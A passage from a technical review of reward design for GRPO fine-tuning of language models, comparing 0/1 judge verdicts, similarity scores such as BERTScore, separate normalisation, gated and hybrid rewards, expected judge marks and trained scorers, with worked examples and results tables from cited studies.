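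Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues did, nearly removes the reversal. But parts of the reward that have a narrow range can then lose all their influence, as happened in the tool-calling experiment.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, five times with each method. The table shows average test results.

| Policy | Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
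|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO on the sum | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | Sum, no division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | Separate normalisation | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | GRPO on the sum | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | Separate normalisation | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Without the division, the smaller model never learned the format, which earned at most 1 point, while the graded part had a range of 6 points. Separate normalisation gave the best results, but the plain sum also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 17.88% and its rate of correct formats from 4.74%.

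Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, got much less favourable results for *GDPO*. They trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and to call tools in the right format. Their method, DVAO, multiplies each part's weight by the standard deviation of its rewards in the group, so parts with more variation count for more. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task and policy | Rewards summed | Advantages summed | *GDPO* | DVAO |
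|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 38.99 | 38.75 | 13.41 | 42.19 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 46.26 | 45.42 | 14.69 | 47.49 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.02 | 53.47 | 52.73 | 56.66 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.38 | 44.25 | 60.13 | 63.00 |

"Advantages summed" is separate normalisation without the batch step. It roughly matched the plain sum in mathematics, where adding the batch step cut accuracy by about two thirds. *GDPO* recommends that step because runs without it sometimes failed to converge. The two papers used different models, data and settings, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but separate normalisation evidently isn't a reliable improvement.

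DVAO wouldn't prevent the reversal in the example either. When all the verdicts are the same, their standard deviation is zero, so DVAO gives all the weight to similarity. A's advantage would be +1.62 if it passed and −1.52 if all four answers failed.

*DVAO* also proves that summing the rewards first gives a larger average squared advantage than summing separately normalised advantages whose weights add up to 1, unless the parts agree perfectly. In the example where only A passes, the average square is 1 for the plain sum and 0.06 for the separately normalised version with equal weights, because the two parts largely cancel. Jiang and colleagues infer from the theorem that summed rewards cause erratic updates. However, GRPO gives an average square of 1 for any reward, mixed or not, unless all the rewards in the group are equal. The theorem therefore shows that separate normalisation shrinks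 the update when the parts disagree, not that a mixed reward is less steady than a 0/1 reward or a similarity score alone.

### Using the 0/1 part as a gate

A gate gives the graded reward only to answers that pass the 0/1 test:

r = v + s if v = 1

r = 0 if v = 0

The changed verdict then moves A's advantage between +1.73 and 0, as it would with a 0/1 reward alone. The gate does this by giving all failing answers the same reward, whatever their similarity scores, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer narrowly fails. If all the answers pass, the update still depends entirely on similarity.

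Liu and colleagues tested a gate on two competing goals in mathematics, giving correct answers and keeping them under 4,000 tokens. At first, each goal had its own 0/1 reward. The length limit was easier for DeepSeek-R1-7B to meet, and reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then added the gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

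| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | Separate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO on the sum | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate made the policy prioritize correctness, but also led it to write more long answers. This is useful evidence about prioritizing one reward over another, but both rewards were 0/1, so it doesn't show how a gate works with a graded measure of quality.

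Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, used a softer gate to combine rule-based rewards for tool calls with a model judge's marks for reasoning. They compute one advantage from the rules alone (A_rules) and another from the sum of the rules and the judge's marks (A_sum), then mix them:

A = (1 − w) × A_rules + w × A_sum

Here w grows as the spread of the summed rewards increases relative to that of the rule-based rewards. The method sets w to zero if it would exceed a preset threshold, to limit the damage from judging errors. It also multiplies the result by a weight for the question's difficulty.

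When the researchers removed this gate and used only the summed reward, accuracy on conversations with several turns fell from 52.12% to 48.12% for a 4-billion-parameter policy. It also fell for two other policies, from 40.50% to 38.12% and from 18.62% to 15.50%. However, if the rule-based rewards in a group all tie, w is almost 1. A gate with any threshold clearly below 1 then removes the judge's marks, leaving the policy nothing to learn from in that group.

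### Graded scores within verdict groups

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (*Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2025) wanted to grade failing answers without letting any of them outrank a passing one. Their method, HERO, uses a program to check the final answer to a mathematics problem and a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, to score the whole answer. The reward model's score is a learned judgement of quality, not a measure of similarity to a reference.

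HERO divides the answers to a question into those that pass the check and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's score q so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

u = (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q)

The reward is then

r = −α + 2α × u for a failing answer

r = 1 − β + 2β × u for a passing answer

For problems that are easy to check, α and β are set to 0.05, so failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A constant in the denominator of u prevents division by zero when all the scores in a set are the same.

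HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary more. The paper's formula multiplies every reward in the group by this weight, but the weight would cancel out if GRPO then divided by the group's standard deviation. Yet the average on easily checked tests was 62.0 with the weighting and 60.8 without it. Either the training code applied the weight after that division, it skipped the division, or the gain was due to chance.

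The table compares HERO with each of its two parts used alone on Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model on either 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check easily, 2,000 whose answers were hard to check, or an equal mixture of the two. For the tests with hard-to-check answers, GPT-4o marked the model's answers by comparing them with reference solutions.

| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model only | Program check only | HERO |
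|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every row. It also did best on all six averages for a second model, OctoThinker-8B, beating the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The reward-model baseline may contain an error, because its scores on each of the four easily checked tests are identical after training on hard and on mixed problems. HERO's lead over the program check doesn't depend on those scores.

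The reward model helps partly because the checks are too strict. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best checking program accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. Grading the failing answers also mattered more than grading the passing ones. With graded rewards only for failing answers, the easy-test score rose from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-test score from 62.2 to 68.4. This is good evidence for using graded scores to separate answers that get the same 0/1 reward, if those scores are informative.

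In most groups, AceMath usually scored correct answers above incorrect ones. Tao and colleagues measured this with a statistic that equals 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Its median over groups was 0.92 and its mean was 0.79. BERTScore, which gives a wrong answer to the candy problem about 0.70, might do much worse in the same role.

HERO also wouldn't remove the reversal in the worked example. With the BERTScores in place of the reward model's scores, A's advantage would be +1.73 when it alone passed and −1.52 when all four failed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the narrow range HERO gives failing answers. Without that division, A's advantage would be +0.71 in the first case and −0.06 in the second, so HERO's small α and β would have their intended effect.

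Tao and colleagues write that simply adding the check and the reward model "often destabilizes training", and they give final accuracy as evidence. On the easily checked tests, the weighted sums scored between 55.9 and 58.7, the check alone 58.3, and HERO 62.0. On HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-check tests, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, the check alone 61.0, and HERO 73.2. Adding the rewards therefore worked about as well as using the check alone, and HERO worked far better, but final accuracy doesn't measure whether the simple sums made training unstable.

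The worst failure in the paper came from training on the graded reward alone. On hard-to-check problems, the reward model's average score rose from under 5 to over 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150.

### How to measure oscillation

A researcher could test for oscillation directly by calculating the cosine between each update and the next, where values near −1 mean that the two point in nearly opposite directions. Updates also differ because each batch contains different questions, so the researcher would need to train with the 0/1 reward, the similarity score and their sum on the same questions in the same order. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The researcher could also record the policy's probability of producing certain fixed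 answers and count how often each probability switches between rising and falling.

Most published measures are less direct. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, for example, relied on entropy and policy change, and it never mixed its two rewards. The loss, which training software usually displays, is a poor guide. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so until the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, the loss is also zero, however good or bad the answers are. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to such displays, says that an oscillating GRPO loss usually doesn't indicate a problem.

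No published experiment appears to have measured whether adding a judge's 0/1 verdicts to BERTScore makes updates oscillate. The claim that it does is based on the mechanism in the worked example and on less direct evidence from other reward mixtures.

Some of that evidence comes from training curves. Jiang and colleagues report that the length reward fluctuated more with summed rewards than with DVAO, but answer length fluctuated more with DVAO. They also smoothed all their curves over 15 steps, which would hide quick alternation between opposite updates. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on summed rewards began to lose accuracy after about 400 steps, while accuracy kept improving when the rewards were normalised separately. Both rewards in those runs were 0/1, so the decline can't be due to mixing two scales.

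Lin and colleagues use a theorem to argue that conflicts between rewards make training unstable. The theorem sets an upper limit on the expected policy improvement from an update. Noisier updates raise that limit, so the theorem can't show that noise does harm. They report accuracy in their experiments but don't measure oscillation.

In a Hugging Face forum post, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user also reports trouble with small runs on a Mac that combined a format reward with a custom accuracy reward. The format reward rose quickly to nearly 1 but then didn't settle. Combining the rewards is only one of many possible causes, since the runs used a small model and groups of four, with no comparison run.

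### A schedule from one reward to the other

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* comes closest to testing a mix of the two rewards. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 1,000 GSM8K problems for 200 steps, with one question per step and four answers per question. Each reward had one run, all with the same random seed, and the final test had 100 problems.

The "hard" reward gave 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus, such as 0.2, for the right format, capped at 1 in total. The continuous reward combined four measures: how close the number was to the correct one, how probable the text was under a language model, how much the text resembled reasoning (based on its length, step words and mathematical symbols), and whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. None of the runs used a judge or BERTScore.

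The hybrid reward moved gradually from one to the other. In the continuous-to-hard version, the weight of the hard reward at step t was

w(t) = 0 before step 50

w(t) = (t − 50) / 100 from step 50 to step 150

w(t) = 1 after step 150

The continuous reward had weight 1 − w(t). The opposite schedule swapped the weights.

Under this schedule, the continuous reward's effect ends abruptly in groups where all four answers have the same hard reward, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the continuous reward's weight. At step 149 that weight is only 0.01, but the continuous reward still produces full-size advantages, and at step 150 it has no effect.

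The paper calculates stability as 1 / (1 + variance of the reward). The last column of the table gives the variance implied by the published stability score.

| Reward | Accuracy | Stability | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.862 | 0.160 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 | 0.098 |
| Continuous to hard | 33% | 0.755 | 0.325 |
| Hard to continuous | 33% | 0.904 | 0.106 |

Any variation in average reward lowers this score, including steady improvement, so it doesn't measure oscillation. A run whose average reward rises steadily through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a variance of 0.05 and a stability of 0.952. A run that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a variance of 0.01 and a higher stability of 0.990. The score also puts hard rewards at a disadvantage, because a 0/1 reward has the highest possible variance for its mean.

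The method clips the hybrid reward to between 0 and 1, and the variance of numbers in that range can't exceed 0.25, yet the published score for the continuous-to-hard schedule implies a variance of 0.325. The paper calls this the variance of "accumulated rewards", which may mean something other than the variance of the individual rewards.

Even at face value, the scores don't show that mixing causes instability. Both schedules mix the rewards for the same number of steps and over the same range of weights, but one has the lowest stability score in the table and the other nearly the highest. The accuracy results are also uncertain, because with 100 test problems, the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards has a standard error of about 6.6 points if the errors are independent.

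The paper's abstract nevertheless says that training converges faster and is more stable with hybrid rewards than with either pure reward. In the paper's results, though, training with the continuous reward was more stable than with either hybrid and reached its best accuracy just as early.

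## Graded scores from judges and trained scorers

Judges can give graded scores instead of 0/1 judgements, so the case for similarity scores assumes that judges' graded scores would be too unreliable to train on. Several recent studies can be used to check this assumption.

### Marks and expected marks

The simplest method is to have the judge mark each answer on a scale described in its prompt, such as 0 to 10, and use the marks as rewards. For the four answers about why ice floats, a competent judge might give 2 to A, which has the physics backwards, 9 to B, 8 to C and 1 to D. GRPO turns these marks into advantages of −0.85, +1.13, +0.85 and −1.13. As with 0/1 verdicts, the two correct answers become more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, but B gets a stronger push than C. By contrast, the similarity scores in the same example pushed A up the most.

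Two answers can still get the same mark. However, a model judge assigns a probability to every possible mark before it writes one, and these probabilities contain more information than the mark. To calculate the expected mark, the trainer gives the judge the prompt and the answer, reads the probability of each mark, multiplies each mark by its probability, and adds the results. The table shows two answers marked from 1 to 5.

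| Answer | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely mark | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

The first answer's expected mark is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30, or 4.2. Both answers are most likely to get a 4, but their expected marks differ by half a point.

The expected mark also removes sampling noise. If the judge drew the first answer's mark at random from these probabilities, the mark would typically be 0.6 away from 4.2, and the trainer would have to average 36 marks to reduce the typical error to 0.1. The expected mark gives the long-run average in a single call. It works for yes-or-no questions too, since the probability of "yes" is already a graded score. It can't correct a judge that assigns too much probability to the wrong answer.

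Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared expected marks with most likely marks, using four judges and two collections of answer pairs with known human preferences. A judge earned one point for giving the preferred answer the higher mark and half a point for a tie. The expected mark was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows the percentage accuracy on one collection, RewardBench, when the judges marked each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9.

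| Judge | Most likely mark, reasoning first | Most likely mark, no reasoning | Expected mark, reasoning first | Expected mark, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

For the two judges whose tie rates the study reports, almost all of the improvement without reasoning comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely marks tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected mark picked the preferred answer in 69% of these. Breaking the ties this way adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 of the 7.1 points of accuracy Llama gained. The same calculation gives 3.7 of the 4.0 points for GPT-4o. A judge's expected marks can therefore help identify the better answer even when its most likely marks tie.

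A longer scale doesn't consistently reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale from 9 marks to 99, Llama's most likely marks tied less often (on 24% of pairs), but GPT-4o's tied slightly more often (20%, up from 17%).

Asking the judge for an explanation before the mark made its probabilities for the possible marks more concentrated. With marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. Once the judge has written an explanation, the mark largely follows from it, so the probabilities no longer reflect the other explanations it could have written. When judges scored answers and the researchers used expected marks, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explanations usually helped when judges had to name the better of two answers directly.

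These results come from older judges on fixed pairs of answers, which may be easier to tell apart than several answers from the same policy. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, is closer to the conditions in a GRPO group. They sampled between 4 and 40 answers to each question from one policy, had a judge score each answer from 0 to 100, and kept the one with the highest score. A larger model then graded the chosen answer. The chosen answers beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 comparisons, by an average of 7.8 points when the judge chose from 4 answers and 17.2 points when it chose from 40.

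The result shows that a judge's marks can rank answers from the same policy, which GRPO requires. If the marks had been unrelated to quality, the chosen answers would have been no better than average. The result doesn't show that the criteria were good, because the judge and the larger model used the same ones.

### Counting the criteria an answer meets

Several yes-or-no verdicts can also add up to a graded reward. The trainer lists criteria for a question and gives each a weight, which is negative for a fault. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If z_k is 1 when the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the reward is

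r = (w_1 × z_1 + … + w_K × z_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

The table applies the formula to the answers about ice.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says ice is less dense than water | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says water expands as it freezes | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is clearly written | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States something false | −4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
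| Reward | | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Four verdicts can produce up to 16 different rewards. However, the trainer needs a separate list of criteria for every question, and writing these lists may take as much work as writing reference answers.

Zhang and colleagues used this formula in the training experiments that compared true-or-false verdicts with marks from 0 to 10, so both versions had a graded reward and the marks only made it finer. For eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, the researchers counted how often two answers in a group received the same reward and how often all of them did. Marks produced fewer tied pairs in all eight combinations and fewer tied groups in seven. Training with marks also produced the better policy in seven of eight tests with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

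Other changes to the judge's format show that fewer ties don't always produce a better policy. The table gives results for the policy Qwen3-1.7B. In the standard format, the judge writes a critique before each verdict and assesses one criterion per call. The "main test" uses questions from the same collection as the training questions, and the "outside test" uses questions from a different one.

| Judge and subject | Format | Tied pairs | Tied groups | Main test | Outside test |
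|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Standard | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | No critique | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.323 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Standard | 38.0% | 8.4% | 0.313 | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | Verdict first | 45.5% | 14.2% | 0.324 | 0.261 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Standard | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.516 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.494 | 0.547 |

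In the first comparison, leaving out the critique made tied groups six times as common, yet the trained policy was just as good. With the small judge, giving the verdict before the critique produced more ties than the reverse order for both policies and both subjects, but it also led to a higher average score for the trained policy on all eight tests. This may be because some of the distinctions that prevent ties are judging errors. The tie counts cover only the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so ties may have mattered more later.

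In the last comparison, putting all the criteria in one call made ties much more common, and the policy did worse on both tests. But this format also made the small judge more lenient and less accurate, so the ties may not have caused the decline.

A more accurate judge didn't always train a better policy. Zhang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy by comparing it with three larger models. Asking GPT-OSS-20B for graded scores instead of 0/1 judgements lowered its accuracy in all four of its settings, but the scores usually trained a better policy. With Qwen2.5-3B, graded scores raised accuracy in three settings but usually trained a worse policy.

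However, the accuracy measures for marks and verdicts aren't fully comparable, because a verdict is either right or wrong, while a mark of 7 counts as 90% accurate if the larger models' average is 8. The other format changes gave more consistent results. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and led to the worse policy in 10 of 16 tests. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate of the three critique formats in five of eight settings and led to the best policy in 12 of 16 tests.

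### Spreading a verdict over an answer

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward finer within an answer instead of between answers. It keeps the yes-or-no verdicts but divides the resulting reward among the answer's tokens. It estimates each token's contribution to the verdict by multiplying the token's vector by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that vector. It then converts these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1. Each token's advantage depends on its own share of the reward and the shares of all later tokens.

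The researchers tested this method in training, using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge. The method beat ordinary GRPO on all four medical and scientific tests for each of three policies. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the smallest policy scored 44.5 with it and 39.5 with ordinary GRPO.

The method doesn't help rank two answers with the same verdicts, because their total rewards are equal. It does produce updates in tied groups, but some of these are hard to justify. Suppose every answer in a group passes and has three tokens with shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The rewards still to come are 1.0 at the first token, 0.8 at the second and 0.1 at the third, so the advantages are +0.95, +0.43 and −1.38. Training would discourage the last token of every answer, even though all of them passed.

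### What pass-or-fail verdicts hide

Pass/fail verdicts from a judge can also hide changes in the policy from the trainer. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a cutoff. If all the scores on a criterion move proportionally closer to the cutoff or further from it, none crosses it, so no verdict changes.

Suppose the hidden scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the judge passes every answer above 0.60. Halving each score's distance from 0.60 raises the mean to 0.55 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.10, but the pass rate stays the same. If the judge also had a middle grade for answers between 0.40 and 0.60, which partly meet the criterion, the change would be visible because more answers would receive that grade.

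| | Not met | Partly met | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% |
| After | 6.7% | 62.5% | 30.9% |

The pass rate shows only how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cutoff, so many pairs of mean and standard deviation give the same pass rate. Adding a second cutoff, which makes three grades, gives a second equation, and the two equations determine the mean and the standard deviation. Cole proves that three grades are enough to remove this ambiguity when the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. More grades can still reveal some changes within a grade.

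Even continuous scores from a judge can fail to distinguish better answers from a more flattering or confident style. In Cole's model, a general improvement in quality raises the scores on all criteria, but by more on some than on others. If a change in style raises each score by exactly as much as a real improvement would, the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points but whose grades on seven criteria had the same distribution. Distinguishing them would require outside evidence, such as known correct answers or an independent judge. A similarity score has the same limitation, since it can rise when an answer is better or when its wording is closer to the reference.

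Cole tested whether three grades are more useful than two, using a Qwen3.5-27B judge's grades for answers to mathematics and science problems. Each of the 14 test cases stretched the fitted scores on one criterion by a factor of 1.5. None of these changes affected the distribution of pass-or-fail verdicts, but with three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected each change at least 96.5% of the time.

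This estimate is optimistic because the test used both distributions, which a trainer wouldn't know in advance. The changes Cole tested were also artificial, and searches of answers from real training runs found no harmful change that was completely hidden. On a third set of questions, HealthBench, the model of general improvement fitted the data worse than assuming no change. The results are a reason to keep a judge's grades when monitoring training, but they don't show that a policy trained on three grades would be better than one trained on two.

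### Judges that give almost everything full marks

A graded scale is useless if the judge gives every answer the same mark. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, encountered a judge that came close to this. They trained a policy to write reasoning that a second, fixed model used to write a program. The reward was

r = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. Uplift is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B scored quality against a written list of criteria and gave exactly 1.0 to 573 of 600 logged samples.

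Han and colleagues prove a lemma about constant scores. Let q be the second model's success rate with a given piece of reasoning and q_0 its success rate without any. If the judge gives every piece of reasoning in a group the same score c, the expected reward is

0.5 × (1 + c) × q − 0.5 × c × q_0

Since c and q_0 are the same throughout the group, the reward ranks the reasoning exactly as q does, and the judge contributes nothing.

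The paper adds that nearly constant scores have approximately the same effect, but this can fail under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four pieces of reasoning all lead to success with an uplift of 0.5, and the judge gives three of them 1.0 and one 0.9. The rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.725, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. An unreliable judge that almost always gives full marks could therefore still do harm when it gives a slightly lower score.

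The table shows average success rates on programming tests for Qwen2.5-7B policies trained with different rewards. The trained scorer is a model that learned from examples to grade reasoning.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success only | 52.28% |
| Success, and the prompted judge's quality score times uplift | 51.54% |
| Success, and the trained scorer's quality score times uplift | 54.89% |
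| Success, and the trained scorer's quality score without uplift | 51.55% |

The prompted judge gave no improvement over rewarding success alone, while the trained scorer added 2.6 percentage points. The scorer was trained on groups of reasoning for the same problem, each with one good example and several versions containing deliberate errors. On new mathematics problems, it gave the good reasoning an average score of 0.933 and the flawed versions 0.273. The score is based partly on expected grades, calculated from the probabilities of five grades on each of five aspects of quality.

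But the trained scorer only helped when the reward multiplied its score by uplift. Adding the score directly to the reward gave a worse result than rewarding success alone, so its scores for reasoning quality weren't a sufficient guide on their own.

The saturated judge was a small model from 2024, and its behaviour doesn't represent all judges. In the standard format used by Zhang and colleagues, 3% to 8% of groups tied, even with a 3-billion-parameter judge. A trainer can check for saturation before training by having the judge mark a few hundred of the policy's answers. The expected mark might also separate answers that receive the same written mark, but Han and colleagues used only the written marks.

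### Small encoders trained to grade

A trained scorer can be much smaller than a typical model judge. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters that reads a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer together and outputs the probability that the candidate is correct. It learned from about a million answers that a larger model had labelled correct or incorrect. On a sample that people also labelled, the larger model agreed with them 97.5% of the time.

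Unlike BERTScore, an encoder that trains on labelled answers can learn that a changed number usually matters and a changed synonym usually doesn't.

The table compares the encoder's accuracy with that of a rule-based check and a prompted judge. The rule-based check extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. The judge is more than 50 times the size of the encoder.

| Test | Rule-based check | Gemma-3-12B judge | Trained encoder |
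|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73.3% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SQuAD-v2, questions about a passage | 72.3% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 77.0% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

On DROP, which was not in its training data, the encoder did worse than the judge but much better than the rule. It takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor, so using it as a reward would take little compute.

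The study tested the encoder on finished answers, and its results don't show how training on the encoder's score would change a policy. The encoder learned from correct-or-incorrect labels on questions with definite answers, so its probability is a graded measure of how likely an answer is to be correct. That measure may not help much in judging which of two correct explanations is better. Once trained, the encoder needs no judge prompt, but bias in the instructions given to the larger model can carry over through the labels. PrefBERT, another small encoder, grades open-ended answers and has served as a reward in GRPO.

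## Training experiments: similarity scores against judges and reward models

A scorer that ranks finished answers well may still train a poor policy, so the most direct evidence comes from training copies of one model on different rewards. Five studies compared a similarity score with a judge, reward model or trained scorer this way. Pappone and colleagues trained a model to explain exam answers. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, trained one to recognise emotions in video clips. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained one to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal vectors. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* introduced the scorer PrefBERT and tested it on open-ended questions. Chang and colleagues trained models to follow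 general instructions.

| Study | Similarity reward | Rival reward | Scale of the rival | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pappone and colleagues | Whole-text cosine, ROUGE-L | Model judge | Not reported | Cosine |
| Han and colleagues | Cosine between short phrases | Model judge, two versions | Graded (1 to 10), or a check of each phrase | Cosine |
| Zhao and colleagues | BERTScore | Model judge | Graded (0 to 4) | Judge |
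| *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* | ROUGE-L, BERTScore | PrefBERT, reward model | Graded | PrefBERT |
| Chang and colleagues | BLEU | Reward model | Graded | About equal |

No study in the table reports using a judge that only passed or failed each answer. The results therefore provide evidence about where a graded reward should come from, but little evidence about whether it is better than a 0/1 reward. PGSRM and HERO did compare the two, but their 0/1 rewards came from automatic checks rather than a judge.

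### Where similarity beat a judge

Pappone and colleagues trained an Italian version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on about 4 million tokens of textbooks, then on exam questions with tutors' explanations, and finally with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling six answers per question. The reward had four parts: similarity to the tutor's explanation, a point for the correct answer, a point for the right format, and a reward for writing out some reasoning first. In other runs, they replaced similarity with ROUGE-L or a model judge and kept the other three parts.

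The similarity part includes a correction. Exam explanations resemble each other in style and vocabulary, so the cosine between any two of them tends to be high. The researchers therefore averaged the vectors of a random set of texts from the dataset and subtracted each answer's cosine with that average:

R = 4 × (cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average))

The factor of 4 spreads the reward over roughly 0 to 1, which matters because the reward is added to other parts worth a full point. The table shows the effect on made-up cosine values.

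| Answer | Cosine with reference | Cosine with average | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic explanation | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Specific explanation | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Answer even less typical than the reference | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

The generic explanation has the higher cosine with the reference, but the specific one gets more than twice the reward. BERTScore's baseline rescaling can't reorder answers like this, because it subtracts the same number from every score. The last row shows that, as a side effect, an answer can earn more than a perfect copy of the reference if its vector lies further from the average than the reference's does. Pappone and colleagues report that rewards stayed between about 0 and 1 in practice, so the policy probably didn't move far toward such answers.

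To compare the trained models, three language models read pairs of anonymised explanations for logic, mathematics and physics questions and chose the better one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of d points implies an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column of the table applies this formula to each model's lead over the judge-trained policy.

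| Training | Elo | Expected wins against the judge-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554.4 | 60% |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 59% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 54% |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 | 53% |
| Textbooks and tutors' explanations | 1484.7 | 51% |
| GRPO with a judge | 1480.6 | |
| None of these stages | 1466.8 | 48% |

The judge-trained policy was no better than the model trained only on textbooks and tutors' explanations, so the judge's reward apparently didn't help. Other studies have trained good policies with judges, which suggests that something was wrong with this judge. The paper doesn't give its prompt or scale, so it's hard to know what. The result is evidence for the similarity reward, which clearly improved the explanations, but much weaker evidence against judges in general.

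Pappone and colleagues also report a wider spread of ratings for the judge-trained policy and call its training less stable. But they describe the error bars both as the range across the three evaluating models and as the range across three runs, and the runs seem to be repeated evaluations of each policy. A wide bar could mean only that the evaluators disagreed about the policy, and it doesn't show that the policy's updates oscillated.

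Accuracy rose from 0.465 for the original model to 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the judge. The similar results are unsurprising, because every run included the same point for a correct answer in its reward. The choice between similarity and the judge mainly affected how well the policy explained its answers.

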